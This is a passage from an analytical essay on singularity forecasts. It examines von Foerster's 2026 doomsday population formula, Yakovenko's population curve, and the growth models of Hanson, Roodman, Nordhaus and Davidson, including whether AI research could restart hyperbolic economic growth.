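Modis has since added a theoretical reason for the peak, based on entropy, which is roughly a measure of disorder. In a closed system, one that exchanges nothing with its surroundings, entropy rises towards a maximum. Complexity, or how hard the system is to describe, can rise and then fall along the way. The physicist Sean Carroll's favourite illustration is cream mixing into a cup of coffee. When the cream sits on top, the cup is orderly and easy to describe. Halfway through mixing, it is full of swirls and very hard to describe. Once the cream has mixed in completely, disorder is at its greatest, but the cup is easy to describe again.

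Modis turns this into a formula. If S is entropy and C is complexity, then

C = dS/dt,

so complexity is the speed at which entropy grows. If entropy follows an S-curve, complexity follows a bell. Modis admits that the formula isn't general, because entropy stops changing at equilibrium and complexity would then have to be exactly zero.

Human society is an open system. The Earth takes in sunlight and radiates heat into space, so people can go on building complicated things for as long as the sun lasts. Modis agrees that the world of his milestones is a "non-equilibrium open system". He answers, citing the physicist W. T. Grandy, that the rate at which entropy changes governs events in such systems. That would make C important, but it doesn't explain why C should fall.

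The coffee cup analogy doesn't support Modis's date for the peak in complexity either. He describes the final state of the universe as one in which even the black holes have evaporated. A black hole as heavy as the sun would take about 10⁶⁷ years to evaporate. If complexity peaks halfway to the final state, the peak comes far later than 1990, and the universe has far more than 15 billion years left.

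The entropy argument also changed what the curve represents. In 2002 the bell curve showed the complexity that each milestone added, so after the peak the world would still become more complex, only more slowly. In 2022 the same curve, with the same numbers, represented complexity itself, and its running total represented entropy. The forecast therefore changed from slower growth in complexity to a decline, without any new data or any change in the milestones' dates.

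Modis says that Magee and Devezas corroborated his conclusion in their 2011 paper, *How many singularities are near and how will they disrupt human history?*, which looked at profound social changes over shorter periods. He cites it in 2022 and 2026, each time in one sentence without giving any of its figures, which isn't enough to show that their work supports a peak at any particular date.

His argument from population is more promising, since it at least involves the people who make the inventions. In his fit, the world's population grew fastest in 1997, and his complexity curve follows about 25 years behind, roughly the time a newborn needs to grow up and start contributing. Modis doesn't claim that this proves a causal link. He takes the economist Robin Hanson's remark that a declining population means declining innovation and applies it to a declining growth rate. But when growth slows,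 the population still rises, and so does the number of possible inventors. Hanson's version would put the slowdown after the population peaks, which the United Nations doesn't expect until the 2080s.

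## Von Foerster's population forecast for 13 November 2026

Population forecasts are easier to check than milestone forecasts because governments count people. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted a hyperbola to nearly two thousand years of world population and found that the curve became infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. On that day, the world had about 8.3 billion people.

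### A formula for people who cooperate

The three worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois. Biologists usually assumed that a population grows more slowly as it gets more crowded, which produces logistic growth. This model works well for fruit flies in milk bottles, but von Foerster and colleagues thought it might fail for people, because people can talk to each other. Flies compete for a fixed supply of food, while people can form coalitions, and a large coalition may be better than a small one at producing food and avoiding danger. If everyone in a population cooperates, they are in effect a single player in a game against nature.

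They therefore let the growth rate rise with the number of people, N:

N′/N = aN^(1/k), or N′ = aN^(1 + 1/k).

Here N′ is the number of people added per year, and a and k are constants. The solution is

N = K/(t* − t)^k,

where K combines the two constants and t* is the end date, which they called "doomsday". If k is 1, the growth rate is proportional to the population, and the formula is an ordinary hyperbola.

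To find the constants, they collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to the 1950s, leaving out any that seemed to repeat another source. The best fit was

- k = 0.990 ± 0.009
- K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10¹¹
- t* = 2026.87 ± 5.50 years.

The curve typically missed the estimates by about 7 per cent. Its exponent is almost exactly 1, as in the formulas Korotayev later fitted to milestones.

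The choice of 13 November was a joke. The decimal .87 falls in mid-November, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, but the error of five and a half years allowed any date from 2021 to 2032. The paper contains other jokes. Von Foerster and colleagues ran the formula backwards to find "Adam", when the population was one, and got 200 billion years ago, far longer than the age of the universe. They also wrote that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death". By their formula, each person would have had one square metre of land about eleven hours before the population became infinite.

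Von Foerster and his colleagues were serious about the growth, though. They argued that technology had kept up with population for a hundred generations, so hunger could not be relied on to stop it. They said people would have to limit their own numbers through a control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", that cut the average family to just over two children. The economist Javier Birchenall, quoted in IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026), describes the date as a provocative warning, not a literal prophecy.

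### Sixty-six years of results

Here is the formula's prediction for 1 July of each year beside the United Nations figure, in billions:

| Year | Formula | United Nations |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 |
| 2026 | about 475 | 8.3 |

The last United Nations figure, 8.301 billion, is a projection. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) takes it from the 2024 edition of the UN's official forecasts.

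For more than thirty years, the world had more people than the formula predicted. The mathematician Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that population was still above the forecast in 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday. The historian Alan MacEachern, cited in UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026), says it fell below the forecast from about 1993. The two hardly disagree, since actual population dropped below the forecast around the end of 1993, and a little rounding moves that date by a year or more. MacEachern adds that in the 1970s and 1980s the formula's predictions were better than most demographers'.

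The growth rate showed much earlier that the forecast was failing. Under the formula, the growth rate is 0.99 divided by the years remaining until the forecast date, so it has to keep rising. It should have averaged about 1.6 per cent a year in the 1960s, 1.9 in the 1970s, 2.4 in the 1980s and 3.2 in the 1990s. The actual averages were about 2.0, 1.9, 1.8 and 1.5. Growth had peaked at about 2.3 per cent in 1963, three years after the paper came out, according to an ABC News report that IBTimes UK cites.

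This took thirty years to show in the total because the fast growth of the 1960s had put population about 12 per cent ahead of the curve, and that lead took time to disappear. Someone who compared only the totals in 1990 would have found an error of 4 per cent and three decades of good forecasts, although the growth rate had by then been well below the formula's for about ten years. The delay also explains why writers who look at growth date the break to the early 1960s or 1970s, while those who look at the number of people date it to the 1990s or 2000.

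The formula was always going to fail at about this time. By 2002 it required the world's population to grow by 4 per cent a year, about as fast as Kenya's around 1980, which was among the fastest rates anywhere. By 2017 it required 10 per cent. Von Foerster and colleagues wrote that they were extending their evidence by only 4 per cent, meaning that 2026 is 4 per cent further from the time of Christ than 1958 is. But in population, they were extending it from about 3 billion to infinity. The formula had fitted nineteen centuries of population growth, but it was useful for about 35 more years and useless within fifty.

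Their error of five and a half years covers only the scatter of the estimates around this curve, not the possibility that the curve is wrong. Even a slightly different exponent changes the date. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page with an interactive version of the model, finds a reasonable fit with an end date of 2100 and an exponent of 1.17.

### A slower curve before 1700

Von Foerster and colleagues supported their date with a back-test. They calculated that Charlemagne, given the population figures up to his own time, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. If that were right, the same hyperbola would have been visible for over a thousand years.

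The physicist Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, came to a different conclusion after fitting estimates from 10,000 BC to 2023. He divides the record like this:

| Period | Pattern of growth | End date of the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–3000 BC | Roughly exponential | None |
| 3000 BC–AD 1700 | Faster than exponential | 3130 |
| 1700–2000 | Hyperbolic | 2030 |
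| After 2000 | Slowing towards a peak | None |

In the earliest period, population grew by a factor of e, about 2.7, every 2,800 years, so it doubled every 1,900 years or slightly more. The abstract gives 2,080 years, but the paper's other figures only work with 2,800. The population estimates for those millennia are rough reconstructions, so the exact number matters less than how slow the growth was.

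Yakovenko explains the shift away from exponential growth with a loop between population and what he calls fitness, F, which includes knowledge, technology and infrastructure. Population grows faster when fitness is higher, and fitness grows faster when there are more people to add to it:

N′ = pFN and F′ = qNF,

where p and q are constants. Dividing the first equation by p and the second by q makes their right-hand sides equal, so N/p and F/q always grow by the same amount. The growth rate of population, pF, is therefore equal to qN plus a constant. When there are few people, the constant dominates and growth is exponential. When there are many, qN dominates and growth is hyperbolic. One rule can produce both patterns without any change in how people behave.

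But it can't account for the acceleration around 1700. Yakovenko finds that growth became about four times as fast as the earlier curve implied, and that the end date moved from 3130 to 2030. If the older pattern had continued, the world would now have about 0.8 billion people.

This undermines the back-test. Elizabeth I died in 1603, so all her data would have come from before the change. With Yakovenko's curve for that period, she would have predicted doomsday in 3130 and been wrong by eleven centuries. Von Foerster and colleagues used fewer and older estimates and a simpler formula, which may be why Elizabeth's prediction in their back-test was so much closer. Either way, it seems the early record doesn't fix the date closely, and the forecast of 2026 relied mainly on the last two or three centuries.

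Yakovenko attributes the change to fossil fuels. From 1700 to 2000, atmospheric carbon dioxide rose almost in proportion to population, by about 17.7 parts per million for each extra billion people. He suggests that fuel allowed more people to live, and that more people extracted more fuel. This is plausible for the twentieth century but less so for the eighteenth, when much of the world's population growth was in China, where farmers used little coal. Through the nineteenth century, clearing forests and other land also released more carbon dioxide than burning fuel did. Any two quantities that rise steeply after 1700 will correlate closely, whatever the cause.

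### A peak in 2030?

Because population can't become infinite, Yakovenko replaces the hyperbola near its end date with

N = C/√((2030 − t)² + 32²),

where C is about 263 billion. Far from 2030, the 32 hardly matters and the curve is a hyperbola. Close to 2030, it rounds off into a peak of 8.23 billion people, and afterwards it falls as steeply as it rose, to 5.82 billion in 2062. His reason for expecting the curve to bend about now is that hyperbolic growth cannot go on speeding up once large changes in population take less time than a human life.

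Yakovenko's predicted peak is already too low. Statistics Times gives a population of 8.232 billion for 2025 and growth of 0.83 per cent for 2026, while his formula puts growth at about a third of one per cent. He used World Bank figures, which are slightly lower than the United Nations', but the world adds about 70 million people a year, so the difference amounts to only a few months of growth. He accepts that the decline might come a decade or two late, which he considers tiny on the scale of history, but a twenty-year delay would make a large difference to the number of people alive in 2062.

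There are also many ways to round off a hyperbola besides a fall that mirrors the rise. Yakovenko discusses an alternative by the physicist Sergei Kapitza, in which population levels off and stays there. He rejects it because the number of people added each year would peak at the end date on Kapitza's curve, but the actual number had already peaked by about 2000. This rules out Kapitza's curve but doesn't show that population will fall the way it rose.

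Demographers who study births and deaths directly expect a later peak. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* forecasts a peak of about 10.3 billion people in the mid-2080s, then a slight decline. It gives the probability of a peak this century as 80 per cent, up from about 30 per cent a decade earlier. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think the peak will come sooner. According to a Russian news report, APN's *Рождаемость в мире впервые упала ниже уровня воспроизводства населения*, their study found that births are falling in 219 of 236 countries and have stabilised in none of those 219. If this continues, they expect a peak of about 9 billion around 2056.

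Bradshaw et al. (2026) forecast a much higher peak, 11.7 to 12.4 billion between 2067 and 2076, by fitting a logistic curve to the recent slowdown. Like von Foerster and colleagues, they find an earlier phase in which growth sped up as population rose. Flinders University's *Global human population pushing Earth past breaking point* (2026) dates this phase to before the 1950s. After that, growth slowed as population rose. People now mostly agree that population no longer follows von Foerster's curve, but forecasts of the peak still differ by about 4 billion.

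### Why more output stopped producing more people

Von Foerster's loop requires more people to produce more output, and more output to produce more people. The second condition held for most of history. A better plough or a new crop allowed more children to survive, the population grew, and after a few generations the average person was about as poor as before. Economists call this the Malthusian trap, after Thomas Malthus. It kept people poor, but the population growth that followed each improvement also increased the number of potential inventors.

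That connection broke when richer parents began to have fewer children. This change, known as the demographic transition, started in parts of Europe in the nineteenth century and spread to most of the world in the twentieth. Death rates fall first, especially among children, and population grows very quickly for a while. Birth rates fall later, as parents no longer expect to lose children, schooling becomes longer and more expensive, more women do paid work, and contraception becomes easier to get. The first stage helps explain why population exceeded the formula's forecast in the 1960s, and the second helps explain why it later fell below it.

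In dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst*, Frank Swiaczny of Germany's Federal Institute for Population Research says the average number of children per woman has fallen from four in the mid-1970s to about 2.2 now. Population is still rising because the large generations born earlier are now having children and people are living longer.

Von Foerster and colleagues wanted families to average "just a little above two children", and the world average is now at that level. They expected this to be extraordinarily difficult to achieve, and mentioned laws and heavy taxes on large families. Some governments did use coercion, most famously China with its one-child policy. But births also fell in countries that never used it, and the formula did not account for how many children parents wanted.

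Economic output continued to grow after this, but much more of it went into higher incomes. Technology can therefore change fast while the population stays finite. The forecast's failure means that one route to a singularity closed, but there may be others.

### The "cancelled" singularity

The blogger Scott Alexander argued in 2019 that it was the main one. He calls the argument very speculative and credits most of its good ideas to a conversation with the AI researcher Paul Christiano.

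Alexander starts with the time the world economy takes to double, which shortened over thousands of years on a trend that pointed to infinite growth in the early twenty-first century. Around 1960 it stopped shortening, and the singularity, in his words, "got cancelled". He explains that technology depends on the number of people who can invent things, so when population stopped growing hyperbolically, technology and output could no longer grow hyperbolically either.

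On this view, the Industrial Revolution was when output began to grow faster than people could have children, so the extra output raised incomes. It didn't speed up the long-run growth of output. This conflicts with Yakovenko's finding of a sharp change around 1700, since output and population grew almost together before then. Models of world output use the same loop, and a central dispute about them is also whether the long record is one curve or several.

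Industry partly made up for the missing people. A farmer with a tractor can do the work of many farmers without one. But Alexander points out that tractors can't invent anything, so they increase output but not the number of inventors.

The timing is a problem for Alexander's argument. Population kept growing after 1960 and stayed above von Foerster's curve until 1993. In the simplest version of the loop, technology grows at a rate proportional to the number of people. The world has about 2.7 times as many people as in 1960, so technology should be improving 2.7 times as fast. But world output grew by about 5 per cent a year in the 1960s and grows by about 3 per cent now, so something besides the fall in births must have slowed it. Alexander mentions a likely cause, that the easiest discoveries come first and later ones take more work. He also notes that a growing share of people have become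 researchers, which makes it harder to explain the slowdown by a shortage of inventors alone.

He then suggests that artificial intelligence could restore the loop. If machines can do research, money can buy researchers directly, without waiting for children to be born and grow up. More output pays for more machines, and their discoveries raise output again. The machines would not need to be much cleverer than people, as long as more spending kept producing more useful research.

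The growth law for knowledge shows how much this would change. Add the number of researchers, L:

X′ = gLX^φ.

If L stays fixed, this is the earlier law, which needs a φ above 1 to reach infinity. If output buys researchers and L therefore grows in proportion to X, the law becomes

X′ = gX^(1 + φ),

with the proportion absorbed into g. This reaches infinity whenever φ is greater than 0. Discoveries could become harder relative to the knowledge people already have, and growth would still be hyperbolic. Only at φ = 0 does it become exponential, and below that it is slower still. In Kendiukhov's model, the same extra power of X appears when AI takes over the engineering.

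The new loop could also be missing a part, as the old one was. Discoveries may depend on experiments, clinical trials or materials that extra machine researchers can't speed up, in which case L would grow without X′ growing in proportion. Alexander expects a bottleneck like this eventually, though he thinks things could become very strange before then.

There would also be no reason to expect a restored hyperbola to end in 2026 or 2030. Those dates came from how fast people had been having children since about 1700. The new date would depend on when machines can do research without much human help, how quickly people can build more of them, and the value of φ, none of which anyone can infer from the population record.

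## World output over ten thousand years: Hanson, Roodman and Nordhaus

Population stopped following a hyperbolic curve when richer parents began to have fewer children, but the world economy kept growing. Some economists therefore look for a singularity in gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. Robin Hanson divides its history into a few long phases and thinks another could begin within a century. David Roodman fits a single curve to it that becomes infinite in about 2047. William Nordhaus looks for early signs in recent American data and concludes that a singularity is probably a century or more away.

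### Hanson's three modes

Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, splits two million years of output into hunting, farming and industry. Output grows exponentially in each mode, but at very different speeds:

| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times |

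Hanson's fit gives industry a doubling time of 6.3 years, but the world economy has never doubled that fast. In the fit, industry complements farming, so farming's slower growth holds industry back for a long time, and present growth is a blend of the two. This implies that growth should still be rising towards about 11 per cent a year, but it has slowed since the 1960s to about 3 per cent. Hanson later gave industry a rounded doubling time of 15 years.

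Hanson expects the next mode to bring a similar jump in the growth rate. Dividing 6.3 years by 246 or 144 gives a doubling time of 9 or 16 days. However, the latest doubling of output took 19 years, from 2000 to 2019, and dividing that by the same factors gives four to seven weeks.

The date depends on how much output grows under one mode before the next overtakes it. Hunting and farming each multiplied output by a few hundred. By the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates, output has grown a little more than two hundredfold since 1700, so the industrial mode may be nearly over. But if growth stays at 3 per cent a year, output will reach 400 times its 1700 level in the mid-2040s and 900 times in the early 2070s, and any of these multiples could count as "a few hundred".

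Three modes give only two jumps to generalise from, which is very little evidence for the size of a third jump and even less for its date. Hanson rightly writes that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century.

The model also doesn't explain what causes a new growth mode, such as industry, to begin. For convenience, its simplest version treats output as a sum of exponentials that have all been running from the start, each too small to notice until it overtakes the others. Taken literally, this means that a mode that doubles every 6.3 years was already present among our ancestors two million years ago, when it produced a fraction of a dollar with some 95,000 zeros after the decimal point.

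In such a model, a new mode would arrive with almost no warning. If it doubled every two weeks, it would make up a thousandth of the economy only 20 weeks before it equalled the rest of the economy. An ordinary-looking economy is therefore evidence neither for nor against Hanson's forecast.

In 2001 Hanson modelled a possible cause of faster growth, machines that can do people's work. In the model, output grows at 4.3 per cent a year before the machines spread. Afterwards it grows at about the rate at which computers improve, which he took to be around 40 per cent a year. The economy would then double about every two years, which is much faster than before but far slower than doubling every two weeks.

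### More people, more ideas

The usual explanation for past acceleration adds invention to von Foerster's loop. More people have more ideas, and an idea, unlike a plough, can serve everyone at once. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer tested whether larger populations grew faster.

A commenter on Roodman's essay *Modeling the Human Trajectory* summarises the main result. From as far back as a million years ago until perhaps two centuries ago, world population grew at a rate roughly proportional to some positive power of its size. The pattern ended when people stopped turning economic gains into more children. The commenter does not find this break mysterious, because models of early growth usually fail at some point, and notes that Kremer adjusted his own model to allow for it.

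Kremer also tested the theory by comparing regions that rising seas separated at the end of the last ice age, which didn't require a million years of population figures. The regions were Eurasia and Africa together, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island. By 1500, Eurasia and Africa had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. The theory predicts this order because larger areas held more people. But there are only five cases, and the regions also differed in climate, crops and animals that people could tame.

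### Roodman's curve with chance in it

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, uses output instead of population and adds random shocks. In simplified form, his model is

growth rate = sY^B + δ + shock.

Y is output, s reflects how much of it people reinvest, and δ (delta) covers steady gains and losses such as depreciation. B measures how strongly a larger economy speeds up its own growth. Because of the shocks, actual history is one of many paths the economy could have taken. On another, an epidemic or a change in climate might have delayed the invention of the wheel by a thousand years.

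Growth is exponential if B is zero, but if B is above zero, the formula without shocks becomes infinite at a definite date. Roodman fits the model to 36 estimates of output from 10,000 BC to 2019 and gets a B of 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, an economy ten times as large grows about three and a half times as fast. Von Foerster's population formula has the same form, with a B of about 1.

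Starting from output in 2019, the model gives a median explosion date of 2047. The probability that output never explodes is about 10⁻⁶⁹, but only if the formula is right and B never changes. Roodman doesn't expect infinite output, which would break the laws of physics, but he thinks the projection may still be right about the direction of change. Output could rise enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or it could collapse if growth destroys something the economy needs, such as natural resources.

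Recent growth has been much too slow for this curve. Without the shocks and δ, the formula gives

growth rate = 1 / (B × years left).

For a singularity in 2047, world output should have been growing by about 6.5 per cent a year in 2019, with 28 years left. The doubling that ended in 2019 should have taken 13 years, but it took 19. A B of 0.55 implies that each doubling takes 68 per cent as long as the one before. If we start from the actual 19 years, the date moves from 2047 to about 2060.

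The date will also keep getting later if growth stays slow. At 3 per cent a year, it moves later by about half a year for every year that passes. Repeating the calculation with the output of 2026 gives a date of about 2051. The model allows for bad luck, so slow growth doesn't refute it, but the slow growth has now lasted for decades.

The model may also treat these decades as more random than they were. Its shocks are independent, so a slow period doesn't make the next one more likely to be slow. A participant in the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* argues that acceleration and stagnation tend to persist, and that allowing for this would delay the explosion by at least 20 to 40 years, which would put it in the late 2060s at the earliest.

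Roodman reports that most of his observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions. If each prediction starts from the previous observation, only a fifth of the observations should fall in that range, so the model's shocks would be larger than those that actually occurred. Roodman acknowledges that his equations tie the size of the shocks to B, which may misstate how random economic history has been.

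Roodman's better argument, a theoretical one, is that economists get steady growth from their models only by assuming that something outside the model, usually population, grows steadily. If output feeds back into labour, capital and technology alike, growth almost never stays constant. The last two centuries of steady growth in the richest countries are then harder to explain than the acceleration before them, and could be a temporary departure from it. Roodman uses this argument against forecasts based only on recent trends, in which world growth settles at 2.5 per cent a year or less as population growth slows and poorer countries catch up.

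### How much of the early record is guesswork

The fit can't be more reliable than the data, and Ben Garfinkel argued in 2020 that the early output figures are largely guesses built from population estimates. Roodman's own description of how he made the figures supports much of this criticism.

Roodman starts with output of $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC, which is an estimated population of 4 million multiplied by $400, his assumption for a bare subsistence income. For AD 1, he uses Maddison's estimate of average income, $467, and he assumes that income rose in step with population between the two dates. Average income therefore rises by only about a sixth over ten thousand years, while population grows more than fortyfold, so almost all the growth in the output series before AD 1 comes from the population estimates.

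This method can get the direction of change wrong for individual periods. The Black Death probably raised average income in Europe, because the survivors had more land each, but in Roodman's series average world income falls from $551 to $541 between 1300 and 1400, because population fell. An older series by the economist Brad De Long has a different problem. His method makes average income rise from $404 to $494 between AD 1 and 1000, while Maddison estimates that it fell from $467 to $453.

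The figures for earlier prehistory are even weaker, and Hanson's hunting mode depends on them. An early version of his paper, Hanson (1998), started from De Long's series but replaced the prehistoric population estimates with newer ones. Roodman checked two of Hanson's choices. One, the figure of 20,000 people two million years ago, comes from genetics and counts only the breeding population from which people today descend, not everyone alive at the time.

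The other figure was half a million people between one million and 500,000 BC, from a 1984 paper by Kenneth Weiss. But the paper assumes 0.28 people per square kilometre over 34.5 million square kilometres, which gives 9.65 million. When Roodman wrote to him, Weiss said he supposed the paper contained a mistake. If the density and area are right and the total is wrong, more people were alive then than in 10,000 BC, so the number of hunters fell over the next half a million years.

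Roodman gives uncertain estimates less weight, using published error ranges of 1 per cent for 2000, 25 per cent for 1700, 75 per cent for AD 1 and 100 per cent for 10,000 BC. His formula gives the oldest figures a third of the weight of the newest. This can't correct the errors that the estimates share because authors have copied and adjusted one another's numbers for decades.

### One curve or a few jumps

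Garfinkel also argued that a few separate jumps fit the record as well as one hyperbola does. If growth followed a hyperbola, it should have sped up throughout the farming era, whereas on Hanson's view of separate jumps, farming societies should have kept roughly the same doubling time until industry arrived.

Kremer and Roodman both rely on the population estimates that Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. Here are the doubling times they imply:

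| Period | Population | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–4000 BC | 4 million to 7 million | 7,400 years |
| 4000–1000 BC | 7 million to 50 million | 1,060 years |
| 1000 BC–AD 1500 | 50 million to 425 million | 810 years |
| 1500–1800 | 425 million to 900 million | 280 years |
| 1800–1900 | 900 million to 1.6 billion | 120 years |

Over the 5,500 years before 1500, growth looks more like a steady exponential than a hyperbola. The typical population was almost eight times as large in the second half of that period as in the first. Output changed almost in proportion to population, so with Roodman's B of 0.55, growth should have become about three times as fast, but it became only 1.3 times as fast. The average doubling time over the whole period is about 930 years, close to Hanson's 909 for farming.

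Defenders of the hyperbola can point to the next row. Population growth roughly tripled between 1500 and 1800, mostly before there were many factories, so a jump at the Industrial Revolution comes too late to explain it. A theory of jumps would need another around 1500, perhaps from ocean trade and new crops, and each extra jump makes the theory look more like a smooth curve. Roodman notes that on log-log axes, the agricultural and industrial revolutions shrink to "gentle undulations" around a straight line.

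The estimates aren't accurate enough to show whether growth sped up during the farming period. If the world had 14 million people in 4000 BC instead of 7 million, the growth rate doubled between the first half of the period and the second. If it had 3.5 million, growth didn't speed up at all. Both numbers are well within the uncertainty.

*Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) finds jumps in growth in better-documented times. It uses total factor productivity, which measures how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. Philippon finds that productivity grows by a constant amount each year, rather than by a constant percentage as economists usually assume, and that this amount rose around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Between those dates, the percentage growth rate falls. If productivity gains one point a year, it grows by 1 per cent when it stands at 100 but by only half a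 per cent when it reaches 200.

A forecaster can calculate the end date of a hyperbola from past growth, but can't date the next jump this way if history consists of jumps. Past jumps show that growth can change abruptly, and perhaps that another jump is due at some point. To predict when, a forecaster would have to know what causes jumps and look for that cause in the present.

### Nordhaus looks for warning signs

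In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), Nordhaus, who won the Nobel prize in economics for his work on climate change, asks what people would see in ordinary economic statistics if computers were about to set off explosive growth.

Much of his answer concerns the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose the economy uses labour, which hardly grows, and information capital, such as computers and software, which improves quickly. If the elasticity is below 1, production still depends on people, and the shortage of labour increasingly holds growth back. If it is above 1, machines take over more and more of the work and help produce more machines, so growth keeps accelerating.

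Nordhaus simulates the second case with an elasticity of 1.25 and machines that improve by 10 per cent a year. Nothing dramatic happens for decades, but after about 70 years growth goes "off the charts". In year 80 wages rise by 200 per cent a year, even though nearly all income by then goes to the owners of capital. The growth rate itself grows exponentially in this model, so output never becomes infinite. Nordhaus therefore has to choose a threshold, and he defines the singularity as the moment when economic growth passes 20 per cent a year.

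Rapid progress in computing isn't enough to bring about a singularity. Nordhaus argues that each sector should be weighted by its economic value. If people spend 3 per cent of their money on computing and it improves by 50 per cent a year, this adds only 1.5 percentage points to overall growth. For computing to transform the economy, people would have to spend a growing share of their money on it as it gets cheaper.

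He tests this with American consumer spending in 89 categories since 1929. On the whole, the share of spending fell slightly in the categories whose prices fell fastest, which slowed growth by around 0.1 percentage points a year. Information goods gained share as a group, but the pattern within the group was inconsistent. Even a strong shift in spending would raise overall growth only to the rate of the information sector, so explosive growth has to come from production.

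The list of production tests changed somewhat after Nordhaus first circulated the paper in 2015. These are the original six, with American data up to the mid-2010s:

| Expected sign | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Close to 1, too uncertain to tell | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth speeds up | It peaked in the 1950s and was about 1% a year in 2000–2014 | Fail |
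| Capital takes a growing share of income | Up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Pass |
| Capital grows faster and faster relative to output | The ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 | Fail |
| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | Its share has risen, though not for computers recently | Pass |
| Productivity speeds up outside information technology | No broad speed-up | Fail |

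The last test addresses a claim by people in Silicon Valley that official statistics miss most of the benefits of digital technology. If computers were improving faster than the statistics show, output in the industries that use them would appear to grow by more than their measured inputs could explain. Nordhaus accepts that the statistics understate some gains, such as those from mobile phones, but finds no sign of this unexplained growth.

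*Are we approaching the singularity?* summarises a later list that adds two signs of a singularity: capital should become very cheap, and wage growth should speed up. Apart from computers, capital was getting cheaper only slowly, and wage growth was slowing, so these tests don't support an early singularity either.

Nordhaus gets his dates by extending the two trends that pass his tests. In his simulation, growth exceeds 20 per cent a year once capital receives 80 per cent of income. Capital's share was about 40 per cent in 2015. If it kept rising at its pace since 2000, it would reach 80 per cent in about 2100, give or take 20 years. The share of information capital would take more than a century to reach that level. In the published article, Nordhaus calls his conclusion that the singularity is not near "tentative".

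The first date is uncertain. Measured from 1990, capital's share rose by only about 0.2 percentage points a year, and at that pace it would reach 80 per cent after 2200. Nordhaus also warns that nobody fully understands why the share has risen. Some of the rise may come from housing or measurement errors rather than from intelligent machines.

*Failed Singularity Model*, a post on Hanson's blog, treats the results as a rejection of the model because four of its six predictions have the wrong sign. This is a little too strong, since Nordhaus counts one of the four as ambiguous. The participant in *Are we approaching the singularity?* who expects stagnation to persist also objects that Nordhaus uses a fairly small amount of recent data and makes strong assumptions about how technology works. Roodman has the opposite problem, since he uses thousands of years of data but models very little of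 how the economy works.

The tests measure the economy as it was, and AI could change the elasticity. Flying a plane with one pilot instead of two doubles the pilot's productivity, and Nordhaus points out that a drone with no pilot makes it infinite. An elasticity estimated when machines mostly helped workers may be a poor guide to the effects of machines that replace them. Nordhaus's data also end before chatbots reached the public. The tests are still the most careful economic case for a distant date, and economists can repeat them as new figures come in.

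### Whether automated research would restart the acceleration

Roodman and Nordhaus disagree more about whether the old feedback loop could return than about the past. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) asks how likely it is that growth will exceed 30 per cent a year ("explosive growth") by 2100. Roodman's model gives a 50 per cent chance of explosive growth by 2043. Davidson wants a theory that explains both ten thousand years of acceleration and about 150 years of steady growth in the richest countries.

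His explanation adds capital to the old loop between output, people and technology. Together, these inputs have increasing returns, so doubling all of them more than doubles output. The demographic transition then took labour out of the loop. Davidson's *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* adds that new ideas are probably getting harder to find. If so, exponential growth needs an exponentially growing population, so there is no reason to expect growth to have risen since 1880.

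This follows from the growth law for knowledge used earlier, X′ = gLX^φ. If the number of researchers, L, grows at a steady rate n and φ is below 1, knowledge eventually grows at the rate

n / (1 − φ).

With n at 1 per cent and φ at −1, knowledge grows by 0.5 per cent a year. If n falls to zero, growth gradually declines towards zero.

Roodman objects to this account because American population growth fell from 2.9 per cent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 per cent in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at about 1.7 per cent. This may well be because the number of researchers grew much faster than the population and Americans also used ideas from abroad, but the share of people who do research can't rise forever. Under this theory, growth will slow unless something replaces human researchers.

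Machines that do research would be such a replacement, and machines that also did all other work would have a larger effect. Suppose output is A × K, where K is the stock of machines and A is the level of technology. If people reinvest a share s of output in machines, the stock grows at the rate sA. This growth is exponential even without new technology, and any improvement in A makes it faster.

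Now suppose that technology improves only slowly as the machines multiply, in proportion to K^(1/m). With m at 3, doubling the number of machines improves technology by 26 per cent. Suppose also that land, ore and other things nobody can copy reduce output by a factor of K^θ, where θ (theta) measures how important they are. The growth rate of K is then proportional to

K^(1/m − θ).

This is Roodman's formula again, with B equal to 1/m − θ. If the machines initially increase by 7 per cent a year, and m is 3 and θ is zero, then growth passes Nordhaus's threshold of 20 per cent after 28 years and becomes infinite after 43. If θ is 0.2 instead, growth becomes infinite after 107 years. If θ is 0.4, growth slows from the beginning.

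In Roodman's own theoretical model, too, growth can accelerate even while the returns to research fall. Resources that nobody can copy are a greater obstacle. Nordhaus is optimistic about them, because the energy needed for a calculation has fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since the first electronic computers. But the resources needed to make steel or grow wheat can't fall by nearly as much.

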